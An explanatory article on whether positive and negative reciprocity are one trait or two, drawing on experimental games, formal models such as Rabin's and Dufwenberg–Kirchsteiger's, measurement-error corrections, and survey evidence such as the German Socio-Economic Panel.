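# Positive and negative reciprocity as separate dispositions, and how to measure them in people and AI agents

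## What positive and negative reciprocity are, and why they were thought to be one trait

Reciprocity is the tendency to respond "nice" to "nice" and "nasty" to "nasty" (Guala, 2010). Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists study it because it may explain why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. Positive reciprocity is the willingness to give something up to benefit someone because that person acted kindly. Negative reciprocity is the willingness to give something up to harm someone because that person acted unkindly. Theorists long thought the two were one trait, and some researchers still give a person or an AI agent a single reciprocity score.

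Suppose Ana and Boris work in the same office. Ana repays every favour, usually with a larger one, but lets it go when a colleague takes credit for her work. Boris forgets favours within the week, but will give up a weekend to write a complaint about someone who slighted him. Each fits half of the definition of "reciprocal", so a score that averaged the halves would put both near the middle and make them look alike. Using a single word for both halves does little harm if people like Ana and Boris are rare, but it misdescribes many people if they are common.

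EconPort's *Reciprocity*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, reproduces a pair of definitions that the experimental economists Cox and Deck gave in 2002. Positive reciprocity is a response to someone else's intentional behaviour that seemed beneficial to the person responding, and negative reciprocity is a response to intentional behaviour that seemed harmful to them. Giving money to a stranger who has done nothing is therefore generosity, and so is most of what people do for a third party. EconPort gives the example of a driver who is let into heavy traffic and later lets in somebody else. This is indirect reciprocity, because the person who gains is not the person who was kind.

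The person responding also has to give something up. An employee who works harder after a generous pay rise spends effort. Strikers lose wages when they stay out longer than they need to in order to hurt a firm they think is unfair.

Finally, the person must be willing to act without any later gain. This separates the dispositions from long-term strategy, such as repaying a supplier to keep the supply coming. In daily life a later gain often follows anyway, so experimenters isolate the disposition by having anonymous strangers interact only once. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, went further and let people pay for punishment that its target would never learn about, and so could not teach anyone a lesson. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid for it.

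### Withholding help, self-protection and spite

Three other behaviours look like negative reciprocity to an observer. The mildest is withholding help. If a colleague refused to cover your shift last month and you now decline to cover hers, you save yourself an evening's work and leave her no worse off than if you had never met. A refusal becomes negative reciprocity when it leaves you worse off than agreeing would, as when the consumer in EconPort's example won't buy from a monopolist at an unfair price, despite being better off with the product even at that price.

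Self-protection benefits the person doing it. A shopkeeper who stops giving credit to a customer with unpaid bills may be angry, but she would do the same if she were calm, because it saves her money.

Spite is harm that does not depend on what the other person did: someone scratches a stranger's car because it is new. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys were as likely to do it when the partner simply had more. (Watson and colleagues reserve "punishment" for harm meant to change the target's future behaviour. Negative reciprocity needs no such aim, and Crockett's hidden punishers could not have had it.)

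In people, the price of harming others helps to separate spite from retaliation. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) had groups of three choose whether to cooperate or defect, then let each member pay to reduce the others' earnings. When spending one token destroyed 2.5 or more, 34% of the defectors punished cooperators, who had done nothing unfair. When spending one token destroyed only one, so that punishing could not put the punisher further ahead, only one of 46 defectors punished anybody, but about 60% of the cooperators still paid to punish defectors. The defectors seem to have wanted to get further ahead, while the cooperators wanted to hurt people who had acted unfairly, and only the cooperators' motive is negative reciprocity.

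### The four games

Most of the evidence comes from four games that people play for real money. In each game, researchers interpret a decision as rewarding or punishing, but each interpretation has a weakness.

In the trust game, two anonymous players start with $10 each. The first can send money to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever is sent. If the first player sends $5, she has $5 left and the second player has $25. He can keep it all, or he can send back $10 and leave both with $15. He gives up any money he returns and the game then ends, so researchers interpret the return as positive reciprocity. In the original 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 30 of 32 first players sent something, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Those who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, but second players varied widely. Of the 28 who had been sent more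 than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

A player may return money without meaning it as a reward, though. EconPort's *Investment Game* (the game's other name) lists altruism and dislike of inequality as rival explanations, since someone with either motive might share the $25 however he got it. Researchers can check by giving other players the same sums to divide when no one has trusted them. Any extra money the trusted players return is a response to the kindness.

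In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so rejecting $2 costs him $2 and the proposer $8. Researchers read such a rejection as negative reciprocity. A player who cared only about money would accept even $1. *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, 2003) reports that the most common offer is half and that responders frequently reject offers below 30%. It also gives evidence that not every rejection is revenge for a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers. A large gift there is a bid for dominance, so responders refuse it to avoid accepting a lower status.

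Neither the ultimatum game nor the trust game measures both dispositions. A responder who accepts a generous offer in the ultimatum game rewards the proposer, but he also gains money himself, so accepting doesn't show whether he would give up money to reward someone. Returning nothing in the trust game hurts the sender, but the receiver keeps more money by doing it, so it doesn't show whether he would give up money to punish someone.

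In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both earn $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always earns a player more, whatever the other does. A player can respond to the other's choice if he moves second or if they play many rounds. Cooperating with a cooperator means earning $3 instead of $5, and researchers read that sacrifice as reward. They often read defecting against a defector as punishment, but it raises the player's own earnings from nothing to $1, so a purely selfish player would do it too. By the definition above, it is withholding help or self-protection. To observe costly punishment (giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another's), experimenters have to add a separate stage, as Falk and his co-authors did. Repeated rounds also make reward harder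 to identify, because a player may cooperate now to get cooperation later.

Gintis and colleagues describe a typical public goods game with punishment. Four players hold 20 points each and choose how many to put into a common account. Each player then receives 40% of the account's total. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 points. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 44 points and the others end with 24 each.

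The players then see what the others gave and can pay to deduct points from them. Each point spent destroys three, so a contributor who spends 4 drops to 20 and brings the free rider down to 32. Researchers interpret paying to punish a free rider as negative reciprocity, and contributing when others contribute as positive reciprocity. They call people who do the latter conditional cooperators.

This game includes both decisions, so it is a natural place to test whether the same people make both. But contributions are hard to interpret because they also depend on what people expect others to do. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, point out that a willing reciprocator who expects the others to give nothing will give nothing herself, and that a selfish player who fears punishment will contribute. They therefore measure each person's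 disposition beforehand, independently of these expectations, by how much he or she would contribute at each level of contribution by the others.

### Strong reciprocity, and why it joined the two

The theory of strong reciprocity combined rewarding and punishing into one trait. Gintis (2000), in *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality*, defined a strong reciprocator as someone predisposed to cooperate with others and to punish non-cooperators, even when neither kinship nor the prospect of repayment can justify it. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, used the term for a tendency to cooperate voluntarily, if treated fairly, and to punish those who do not cooperate. Each definition includes both behaviours, and Gintis and his co-authors explicitly called the combination a trait in 2003.

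People who treated positive and negative reciprocity as one trait could cite an experiment by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger. It divided 141 students into employers, who offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, and employees, who could take the wage and then work as little as they liked. In one version, employers could then spend 1 unit of their own money to raise or lower the employee's pay by 2.5 units. No pair would meet again, so a selfish employer would have done neither. Employers punished 68% of the time when an employee fell short of the contract and rewarded 70% of the time when one exceeded it. Employees fell short on 26% of contracts, compared with 83% when employers couldn't respond, and total earnings were 40% higher even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

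Those two percentages are group averages, so their closeness doesn't show that the same employers both reward and punish. The averages could be this close if each employer did both, or if many employers mainly rewarded and many others mainly punished.

The argument for putting both in one person came from evolutionary models. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, simulated bands of foragers with three types of member. Reciprocators work and punish shirkers by driving them out of the group. Cooperators work and never punish. Selfish members never punish, and they work only as far as the risk of expulsion makes it worthwhile. Let b be what a working member produces, c the cost of working, k the cost of punishing, q the share of Selfish members and s the fraction of the time they shirk. The group shares its output equally, so the payoffs of the two hard-working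 types are:

- Cooperator: (1 − qs)b − c
- Reciprocator: (1 − qs)b − c − kqs

Whenever there is anyone to punish, Reciprocators fall behind Cooperators by kqs, the cost of enforcement. Cooperators don't take over, though, because as they replace Reciprocators, the threat of expulsion fades, s rises, and the Selfish members, who save the cost of working, overtake them. With a working cost of 0.1 and an expulsion cost of 0.3, about two-thirds of the group must be Reciprocators to keep the Selfish members working. An isolated group that starts below that threshold ends up entirely Selfish.

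The outcome changes when there are many groups with some migration between them. Bowles and Gintis started 20 groups of 20 with only Selfish members and ran the simulation 25 times for 30,000 periods. The three types settled at roughly equal numbers, and cooperation stayed high. They also cite a related model by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, published the same year, in which punishment spreads because groups that keep to their norms are less likely to die out.

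So a group needs people who work and people who enforce, and the modellers gave enforcement only to people who also work. This population can include someone roughly like Ana, but not someone like Boris. Weber and colleagues note that such models explicitly leave out people who punish but do not cooperate. Leaving them out creates a correlation between the disposition to work and the disposition to punish. Across individuals, that correlation is 0.5 if the three types are equally common, and it is positive for any mixture that contains both Reciprocators and Selfish members. The model also represents positive reciprocity only loosely, because Reciprocators work unconditionally rather than to reward anyone's kindness.

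Economists reached the same place by another road. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* has a single number for a person's emotional state towards someone else, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment, two sentiments that it takes from Adam Smith. One number for a passing state does not yet make one trait, since a person might be quick to resent and slow to feel grateful. The further step is to give each person one fixed sensitivity. In simplified form, a person maximises

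own payoff + r × kindness × other's payoff

where kindness is positive if the other acted well and negative if the other acted badly, and r is how much the person cares. With r at zero, the person neither rewards nor punishes. As r grows, the person becomes willing to pay more for both. Weber and colleagues find this structure in the leading economic models of reciprocity, and something close to it in models of inequality aversion, where people who do not mind unequal payoffs will neither cooperate nor punish unless it pays.

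There is also a more intuitive argument for a single trait. Punishing a free rider costs the punisher and benefits the whole group, so it is itself a kind of contribution. Someone who won't contribute directly would therefore be expected to leave the punishing to others. Early experiments seemed to support this. In the version of Falk's experiment where punishment was cheap, 68.5% of cooperators punished defectors, while only 40.4% of defectors punished other defectors.

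The theory therefore predicts that, within a population, the people who reward kindness will also be the people who punish unkindness. Strong reciprocity could still explain cooperation if this were false. As Weber and colleagues observe, a free rider who fears a fine will contribute no matter who imposes it, so the rewarders and the punishers might be entirely different people. But the prediction is what justifies a single trait, and the evidence for it is poor. Surveys and experiments have often found the two dispositions uncorrelated, according to *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* (2016). In Weber and colleagues' experiment, the free riders punished about as much as the conditional cooperators.

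## What would show that there are two dispositions and not one

Researchers can test the one-trait view by working out what the formula with one fixed sensitivity predicts. Suppose Dana has just treated Carl well or badly, and Carl can now respond. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is his sensitivity and k is the kindness of her act, he picks the response that gives him the highest total of

own payoff + ρ × k × Dana's payoff

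What k should include is a separate question. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines the outcome of an act with the intention behind it.

Say Carl can spend $1 either to add $3 to Dana's earnings or to take $3 away, and that her act had a k of +0.5 or −0.5. His total then changes by:

- rewarding a kind act: −1 + ρ × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5ρ − 1
- punishing an unkind act: −1 + ρ × (−0.5) × (−3) = 1.5ρ − 1

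The two minus signs cancel, so the sums are identical. If ρ is 1, Carl gains a net 0.5 from either response, so he does both. If ρ is 0.5, he loses a net 0.25 from either, so he does neither. Both responses become worthwhile when ρ passes two-thirds, so no value of ρ makes him do only one. The model therefore cannot represent Ana, who repays favours and ignores slights, or Boris.

Positive and negative reciprocity are separate dispositions to the extent that people's sensitivity to kind acts, ρ+, varies independently of their sensitivity to unkind acts, ρ−. Ana might have a ρ+ of 1 and a ρ− of 0.5, and Boris the reverse. But if everyone's ρ− were exactly double their ρ+, either could be calculated from the other, and a single score would capture both.

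A person with a single ρ can also look one-sided if rewarding and punishing have different prices. In the moonlighting game, which *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* covers, the first player gives money to the second or takes some away. The second can then hand money back one for one, or pay to destroy three times as much of the first player's money. With a ρ of 1 and the same values of k, giving Dana a dollar is worth 50 cents to Carl and costs him $1, so he doesn't reward. Destroying $3 is worth $1.50 to him and also costs $1, so he does punish. If the prices were reversed, he would reward and not punish. A single ρ can therefore produce people like Boris in one game and people like Ana in another, but not both in the same game, because anyone sensitive enough to choose the more expensive response will choose the cheaper one too.

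### What the published models assume

In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) wrote that "the same people" who are kind to kind people also want to hurt those who hurt them. In his equation, a player's satisfaction is the money earned plus a term that grows when the player returns kindness for kindness or unkindness for unkindness. No parameter varies between people, so everyone in the model is equally reciprocal. He supported the claim about returning kindness mainly with public goods experiments and the claim about returning unkindness mainly with the ultimatum game. These results are evidence that people do both, but not that the same people do both.

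*A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) has the published formula closest to the one-ρ formula. It multiplies the kindness a person receives by the kindness that person gives back, and then by a sensitivity, Y, which is never negative. The same Y covers gratitude and revenge, but it can vary between people and between one person's partners. For example, a worker may care a great deal how her employer treats her and not at all how an outsider does. An experimenter who measured rewarding among friends and punishing among strangers could therefore find no connection between the two, even if each person had the same Y for rewarding and punishing any given partner.

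Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second. If the first player cooperates, the second cooperates when her sensitivity to reciprocity, Y, is above 1, defects when it is below 0.5, and randomizes when it is in between. If the first player defects, the second defects whatever her Y is, because defecting also gives her the higher material payoff. The game therefore cannot show whether the same Y explains both responses.

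*Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) tested the theory in that game and in a small ultimatum game. About 80% of first movers acted consistently with either self-interest or reciprocity. But even a perfect fit in each game would not show that a person has the same Y in both.

The model in Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) includes negative reciprocity but not positive reciprocity. A person gives some weight to another's payoff, with one weight for when she is ahead and another for when she is behind. Both weights fall by a fixed amount if the other person misbehaves, but neither rises after a kind act. Positive reciprocity was not strong in Charness and Rabin's data or in other experiments of the time. The model can represent someone who retaliates, like Boris, but it can represent someone who returns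 kindness, like Ana, only as a person who is generous to everybody.

*A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* is harder to classify. In its general form, one person's feeling towards another rises with the other's kindness, and the slope may be steeper on one side of neutral than on the other. For the estimates, however, Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad use a straight line with the same slope for everyone, so people differ only by a constant amount of goodwill or ill will. They recommend letting the slope vary in future work.

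That constant creates a serious rival to the two-disposition view. Suppose Ana and Boris both have a ρ of 0.5, which was too low for Carl to do anything. Ana, however, starts with some goodwill towards everyone and values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents, while Boris values it at minus 20 cents. Add ρ × k to these starting points, with k again at ±0.5, and each of them values a dollar of the other person's money as follows:

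| | Neutral stranger | After a kind act | After an unkind act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Boris | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

Spending $1 changes the other person's payoff by $3, so it is worth paying only if the value placed on each dollar of that payoff is above one-third or below minus one-third. Ana therefore rewards and never punishes, Boris punishes and never rewards, and neither does anything to a neutral stranger. They respond to treatment with exactly the same strength and differ only in how much they like people in general, so their behavior doesn't prove that there are two dispositions, even though it seems to.

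Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, distinguish these cases by defining reciprocity as the change from a person's own neutral baseline, which means measuring each person at least twice. Their participants first made 15 decisions about dividing money with someone they knew nothing about, and later responded to several partners whose earlier choices they had seen. The rate of exchange varied across decisions, which is essential because at a single rate Ana and Boris would both do nothing at baseline and seem identical. With enough rates, an experimenter would find that each moves up by 0.25 after kindness and down by 0.25 after unkindness.

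Subtracting a baseline can hide a real connection between rewarding and punishing, however. If Ana happens to be in a generous mood when the experimenter measures her baseline, her rise after kindness will look too small and her fall after unkindness too large. Across many people, such errors make strong rewarders look like weak punishers and the reverse. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring the baseline twice, using one measurement to calculate the rise and the other to calculate the fall.

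*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) estimated positive and negative reciprocity separately in 174 Swiss students, along with how much each student cared about others' payoffs when ahead and when behind. When ahead, the average student would give up 33 cents to give someone a dollar if they had no history together, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind to them, so positive reciprocity accounts for only the difference of at most 17 cents.

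The students fell into three groups. About 40% responded to both kinds of treatment, and more strongly to kindness. About half responded slightly to unkindness and not at all to kindness, so a single sensitivity to how one is treated can't describe both groups. The remaining 10% or so would pay 78 cents to cut someone's income by a dollar simply because that person had more than they did. In an ultimatum game, where a low offer always leaves the responder with less, these students would be easy to mistake for people with strong negative reciprocity.

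### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can test whether there are two dispositions by checking how strongly rewarding and punishing correlate, and whether they differ in what else they correlate with, what triggers them, and what they lead to.

If one sensitivity produced both behaviours, the people who reward most would also punish most, and the correlation between the two, r, would be close to its maximum of 1 once researchers corrected for measurement error. An r near zero means that knowing how someone rewards doesn't help predict how they punish. This rules out describing people with one number, but it doesn't show that the behaviours have separate causes. For example, emotional people might do more of both, while warm people might reward more and punish less. If emotionality and warmth matter equally and are unrelated, r will be exactly zero, even though rewarding and punishing have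 the same two causes.

It is just as easy to mistake two dispositions for one. Students with plenty of money will hardly notice a dollar, so they may spend more on both rewards and punishments. That alone could produce a sizable correlation between two otherwise unrelated dispositions.

A low correlation between rewarding and punishing might also mean only that the measure of rewarding picked up social pressure. In *Rethinking Reciprocity*, Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014) gave Berkeley students $10 to share with someone who had just shared $1 with them. The students gave $2.39 on average. When other students could leave with the whole $10, without the partner ever learning about the choice, the average fell to $1.71. So some apparent gratitude is reluctance to say no, and there is no particular reason to expect people who are bad at saying no to be keen punishers. But the option to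 leave had a similar effect when there had been no earlier kindness, cutting the average from $2.00 to $1.21. Measuring rewarding against a neutral baseline should therefore remove much of the problem.

Correlations with other characteristics provide a strict test of whether a single trait lies behind both scores. If one does, every characteristic related to the scores only through that trait must correlate with them in the same ratio. For example, if age correlates 0.20 with rewarding and 0.10 with punishing, a measure of trust that correlates 0.30 with rewarding should correlate 0.15 with punishing. If trust instead goes with more rewarding and less punishing, one trait cannot explain the pattern.

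A characteristic can affect behavior in a game without acting through the trait, though. Income, for example, might affect how willingly people spend money in one game but not in the other. Researchers also need to test the difference between the two correlations directly, because one can be statistically significant and the other not even when they are nearly equal, such as 0.11 and 0.09.

Another kind of evidence is that something affects one response but not the other. Suppose an experimenter makes people wait an hour before responding, and the wait halves the punishments but leaves the rewards unchanged. The two responses must differ in some way, but the difference could be in k, how kind the act seems. If people forget an insult faster than a favour, each person might still have a single ρ. Asking people how kind the act seems when they respond would help separate these explanations.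 Even if ρ itself changed, the experiment would show only that the two responses work differently within people. The people who reward most might still be the ones who punish most, just as a drug can lower blood pressure without lowering heart rate even if people with high blood pressure also tend to have a high heart rate.

Different consequences are the weakest evidence of different causes, because giving someone $3 and destroying $3 will affect a group differently even if the same impulse produces both. But consequences may matter most to anyone who wants to predict behaviour, since a second score is worth having if it improves the predictions. Bruhin and colleagues tested their estimates on new games. Strong altruists, the group that responded most to kindness, also gave the largest rewards, while the students who disliked being behind punished the most and gave no rewards. Assigning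 each student to one of three types took 12 numbers and predicted the new choices almost as well as the 640 numbers needed to describe all 160 students individually. So a model can treat rewarding and punishing separately and still be manageable.

### How noise and small samples hide a correlation

Of the four, only the correlation directly shows whether the same people reciprocate both positively and negatively, but careless measurement also produces a correlation near zero. Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013) called for better evidence in a comment titled *Need for Conclusive Evidence that Positive and Negative Reciprocity are Unrelated*.

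A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between people. The rest is noise: a misread question, a bad mood, a slip of the mouse. If the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other, it adds to the variation in each without adding anything to what they share, so it pulls the correlation towards zero. Researchers can reverse this with a standard correction:

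true r = observed r / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between the two dispositions is 0.5, as it would be in an equal mix of the three types in Bowles and Gintis's simulation. A good survey scale asks several questions about each disposition and might have a reliability of 0.8. If both scales do, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A single decision in a game is much noisier. If its reliability is 0.3 for both rewarding and punishing, researchers will observe only 0.15, and could easily report that the two are barely related. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true value in both cases (0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 and 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5).

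The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. Researchers usually get these by repeating the measurement or comparing answers to similar questions, and an error in a low reliability changes the result a lot. The correction also fails when the same noise affects both measurements. Someone who is irritable on the day of the experiment may reward less and punish more than usual, which lowers the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.3 then magnifies the error. Measuring the two dispositions on different days helps.

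Sample size is a separate problem. Even with perfect measures, the correlation in a sample will differ from the one in the population by chance. When the true value is near zero, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 / √n, where n is the number of people:

- for 20,000 people, 1.96 / 141.4 = 0.014
- for 400 people, 1.96 / 20 = 0.098

If a survey of 20,000 people finds an r of zero, the margin of error on the observed correlation is therefore about ±0.014. For an experiment with 400 people, it is about ±0.10. Correcting for noise widens these margins by dividing them by the same square root. With the reliabilities above, the margin on the true correlation is still only about ±0.017 for the survey, but it is about ±0.33 for the experiment, so the true correlation there could be moderate in either direction. Recruiting more people narrows the margin but doesn't stop noise from shrinking the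 correlation. Even with 20,000 people, if each made only one noisy decision, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.15.

Yes-or-no choices can also produce a low correlation when there is only one trait, even without noise. Suppose each person has a single ρ, but punishing costs more than rewarding, so 80% of people reward and only 20% punish. Everyone who punishes then also rewards, but the correlation between the two choices is just 0.25 because most people who reward don't punish. Counting the people who punish without rewarding is more informative. With a single ρ there should be none, while if the choices were unrelated they would make up 4% of the sample. In an experiment with 400 people that is 16 participants, few enough that careless answers could account for many of them.

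## Questionnaires that score rewarding and punishing separately

Questionnaires provide the largest samples, because asking people about their habits costs far less than having them play games for money. One of the biggest samples comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), which has followed a representative sample of households since 1984. The survey first included six statements about reciprocity in 2005. Participants rated how well each statement described them, from 1 ("does not apply to me at all") to 7 ("applies to me perfectly"). Dohmen, Falk and colleagues analysed the answers in *Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans* (2006).

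| Statement, paraphrased | Cost mentioned | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| I return favours | None | More than 60% chose 7 |
| I go out of my way to help someone who was kind to me | Effort | About 35% chose 7 |
| I would accept personal costs to help someone who helped me | Yes | 22% chose 7 |
| I take revenge for a serious wrong as soon as I can, whatever the cost | Yes | About 10% chose 6 or 7 |
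| If someone puts me in a difficult position, I do the same to them | None | About 10% chose 6 or 7 |
| If someone insults me, I insult them back | None | About 10% chose 6 or 7 |

Nearly everybody claims to return kindness to some extent. Fewer than 5% chose 1 for any of the positive statements, and the most common answer was always 6 or 7. People differ much more about retaliation. The most common answer to the negative statements was 1 or 2, but about half the participants chose 3, 4 or 5.

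Dohmen and colleagues then averaged each person's three positive answers and three negative answers separately. Across the 20,774 people who responded to all six statements, the correlation between the two averages was 0.024, with a margin of error of about ±0.014. The true value probably isn't exactly zero, but it is far too small to be useful for prediction. If the scores followed bell curves, about 26% of the strongest quarter of punishers would also be in the strongest quarter of rewarders, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated.

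Noisy answers could produce a low correlation even in a sample this large. Egloff, Richter and Schmukle checked for this in their 2013 comment, also using answers from the panel. They found a correlation of 0.002, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.016, about the width expected from 20,000 people. After they corrected for measurement error, the interval ran from −0.018 to 0.023. It was about one and a half times as wide, which implies that the two scores have a reliability of roughly 0.68, decent for three questions each. Even the top of the corrected interval is far below 0.5, the correlation in an equal mix of Bowles and Gintis's three types, so random noise cannot be masking a shared trait.

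### What the statements measure

The answers could still be measuring something other than a willingness to give something up to reward or punish others. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and only two of the six statements explicitly mention a cost. On the positive side, the cost clearly mattered, since full agreement fell from over 60% for returning a favour to 22% for accepting personal costs. A person's positive score therefore partly reflects whether they return favours when it is easy. The statements also don't rule out a later gain, so a selfish man who returns a generous neighbour's favours in order to receive more could honestly choose 7.

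Agreement with the negative statements barely depended on whether they mentioned a cost. Dohmen and colleagues suggest that people may care less about cost when they are punishing, or that a worse provocation may make up for a higher cost, since the statement about revenge at any cost concerns a serious wrong and the one about insults doesn't. The survey can't separate these explanations because the provocation and the cost change together.

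A bigger worry is that the negative statements may measure temper more than concern for fairness. Returning an insult usually requires no sacrifice, and the original insult may not have been unfair. Taking revenge as soon as possible, whatever the cost, sounds more like losing control than enforcing a norm. Someone who would calmly give up $2 to stop a proposer from keeping $8 could disagree with all three statements and get the lowest possible score for negative reciprocity.

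However, a question that picks up anger may be picking up one of the causes of negative reciprocity, since Dohmen and colleagues note that anger seems to drive much of the punishment in experiments too. Consistent with this, *Who Takes the Most Revenge?* (Eisenberger, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) measured how far people approve of retaliation as a norm and found that those who approved of it more also reported more anger in everyday life. The statements are therefore probably better at identifying people who retaliate in anger than people who punish calmly, and the near-zero correlation is better evidence about the first group.

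The positive statements have a different weakness. More than 60% of participants gave the highest answer about returning favours, so that statement cannot distinguish among them. Such a ceiling weakens correlations, and correcting for noise does not fully restore them, but a strong correlation would not fall to zero. If a single trait produced both scores, nearly everyone who admitted to being vengeful would score close to the maximum for rewarding, and people who scored low on rewarding would hardly ever be vengeful. Answers to the other two positive statements also vary considerably between people.

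Ackermann and colleagues point out that people don't necessarily do what they say they would do. Dohmen and colleagues had no paid decisions from the people in their sample, so they relied on indirect evidence. In an earlier experiment by Fehr and his co-authors, 429 German adults answered questions about trust and then played a trust game for real money, and their answers predicted how much they entrusted to others. This gives some support to questionnaires in general, but trusting a stranger is different from repaying one. More relevantly, older people and married people returned more money in that experiment, and both groups also gave themselves higher scores for positive reciprocity in the panel. There was no similar check on the negative scores.

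### Other questionnaires

In *The personal norm of reciprocity*, Perugini, Gallucci and colleagues (2002) developed a longer questionnaire with 951 British and Italian participants. It has separate nine-question scales for positive reciprocity, negative reciprocity and beliefs about reciprocity. They also tested whether the scores matched behaviour, and found that people with high positive scores and people with high negative scores behaved differently, depending on whether the other person had treated them well or badly and whether they could respond with a reward or a punishment.

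Asking more questions makes scores more reliable. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer all the questions in a scale consistently. *A New Measure of Interpersonal Exploitativeness*, a later study that used the questionnaire, reported an alpha of 0.86 for the positive scale and 0.90 for the negative one. With scores this reliable, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 between the two only to 0.44. The averages resembled the German ones. The mean positive score was 5.83 out of 7 (standard deviation 0.89) and the mean negative score was 3.83 (standard deviation 1.40), so people again differed more about revenge than about returning kindness.

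People can answer a scale's items consistently even if the items don't measure what they are meant to. One of the positive items is about being happy to help someone who politely asks for information, which takes hardly any effort and repays only good manners. The negative scale includes a statement about taking revenge for a serious wrong that is almost word for word the same as the one in the German panel, so similar results from the two questionnaires are weaker evidence than similar results from independent ones.

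Translations of the questionnaire provide some evidence about its structure. Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. *Personal Norm of Reciprocity* tested the Brazilian version on 203 students, and the questions about their own behavior formed one group for negative reciprocity and another for positive. *The Turkish Adaptation and the Reliability and Validity Analysis* tested a Turkish version on 328 students and kept the three scales, but three questions did not work as intended. Dohmen and colleagues likewise found two main components in the six German statements.

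The questions fall into two groups, which supports scoring rewarding and punishing separately but doesn't show that the scores are unrelated. A correlation near zero would be stronger evidence of that. Verbal and mathematical questions, for instance, form separate groups in many tests even though people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Questions can also group together because they have a similar tone, and all the statements about negative reciprocity describe something unpleasant.

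The Global Preference Survey, which the economist Armin Falk and others ran in 76 countries in 2012, describes something closer to a real sacrifice. In one question, participants imagine that they are lost and that a stranger spends about €20 taking them to their destination. They then decide whether to thank the stranger with one of six presents, worth between €5 and €30. The more expensive the present, the higher their score for positive reciprocity. They also rate their willingness to return favours.

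For negative reciprocity, participants rate how willing they are, even at a cost to themselves, to take revenge for very unjust treatment, to punish someone who treats them unfairly, and to punish someone who treats others unfairly. These questions avoid the problem with insults because they all concern unfair treatment and mention a cost. But the answers are combined into one score, so a woman who punishes people for mistreating strangers but ignores unfair treatment of herself could get the same score as a man who avenges every wrong against himself but never acts on a stranger's behalf.

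Falk and his co-authors chose the questions that best predicted decisions students in Bonn made with real money. *The Relationship between Economic Preferences and Psychological Personality Measures* (Becker, Deckers and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiments, which took place in two sessions a week apart. Positive reciprocity was measured as the average amount a student returned in two trust games. Negative reciprocity was measured as the amount a student would pay to punish a partner who had defected in a prisoner's dilemma when the student had cooperated.

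In two later replications of the validation, with about 100 participants each, questions that required an amount as the answer predicted behaviour well, but self-ratings predicted it poorly. Samples this small leave a lot to chance, and self-ratings may be noisier. Still, the result is a problem for research on negative reciprocity, because the global survey and the German panel both measure it with self-ratings. If self-ratings of vengefulness poorly predict how people punish, their lack of correlation with self-ratings of gratitude is also weak evidence about punishment.

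### Who scores high on each side

In the German data, several groups scored higher than others for positive reciprocity and lower for negative reciprocity, which one trait alone cannot explain. These groups were women, older people, people who had passed the Abitur (the exam at the end of the academic track in German schools), and people who said they were in good health.

In *Representative trust and reciprocity*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern for trust. People who trusted others more scored slightly higher for positive reciprocity and lower for negative reciprocity.

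Some of these differences are less certain than others. The sex difference in positive reciprocity was only marginally significant once Dohmen and colleagues controlled for education, occupation and other characteristics, and Fehr's trust game showed no difference between men and women in how much they returned. The sex difference in negative reciprocity remained significant with all the controls. A survey from a single year cannot show whether people become more grateful and less vengeful as they age or whether those born earlier always were. Taller people scored higher for positive reciprocity, but height had no detectable effect on negative reciprocity. This is weaker evidence for separate dispositions than a trait that raises one and lowers the other, because height's effects on the two may be nearly equal.

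University students scored lower than other people on both positive and negative reciprocity. The participants in experiments are usually students, so the results may understate how much the general population rewards and punishes.

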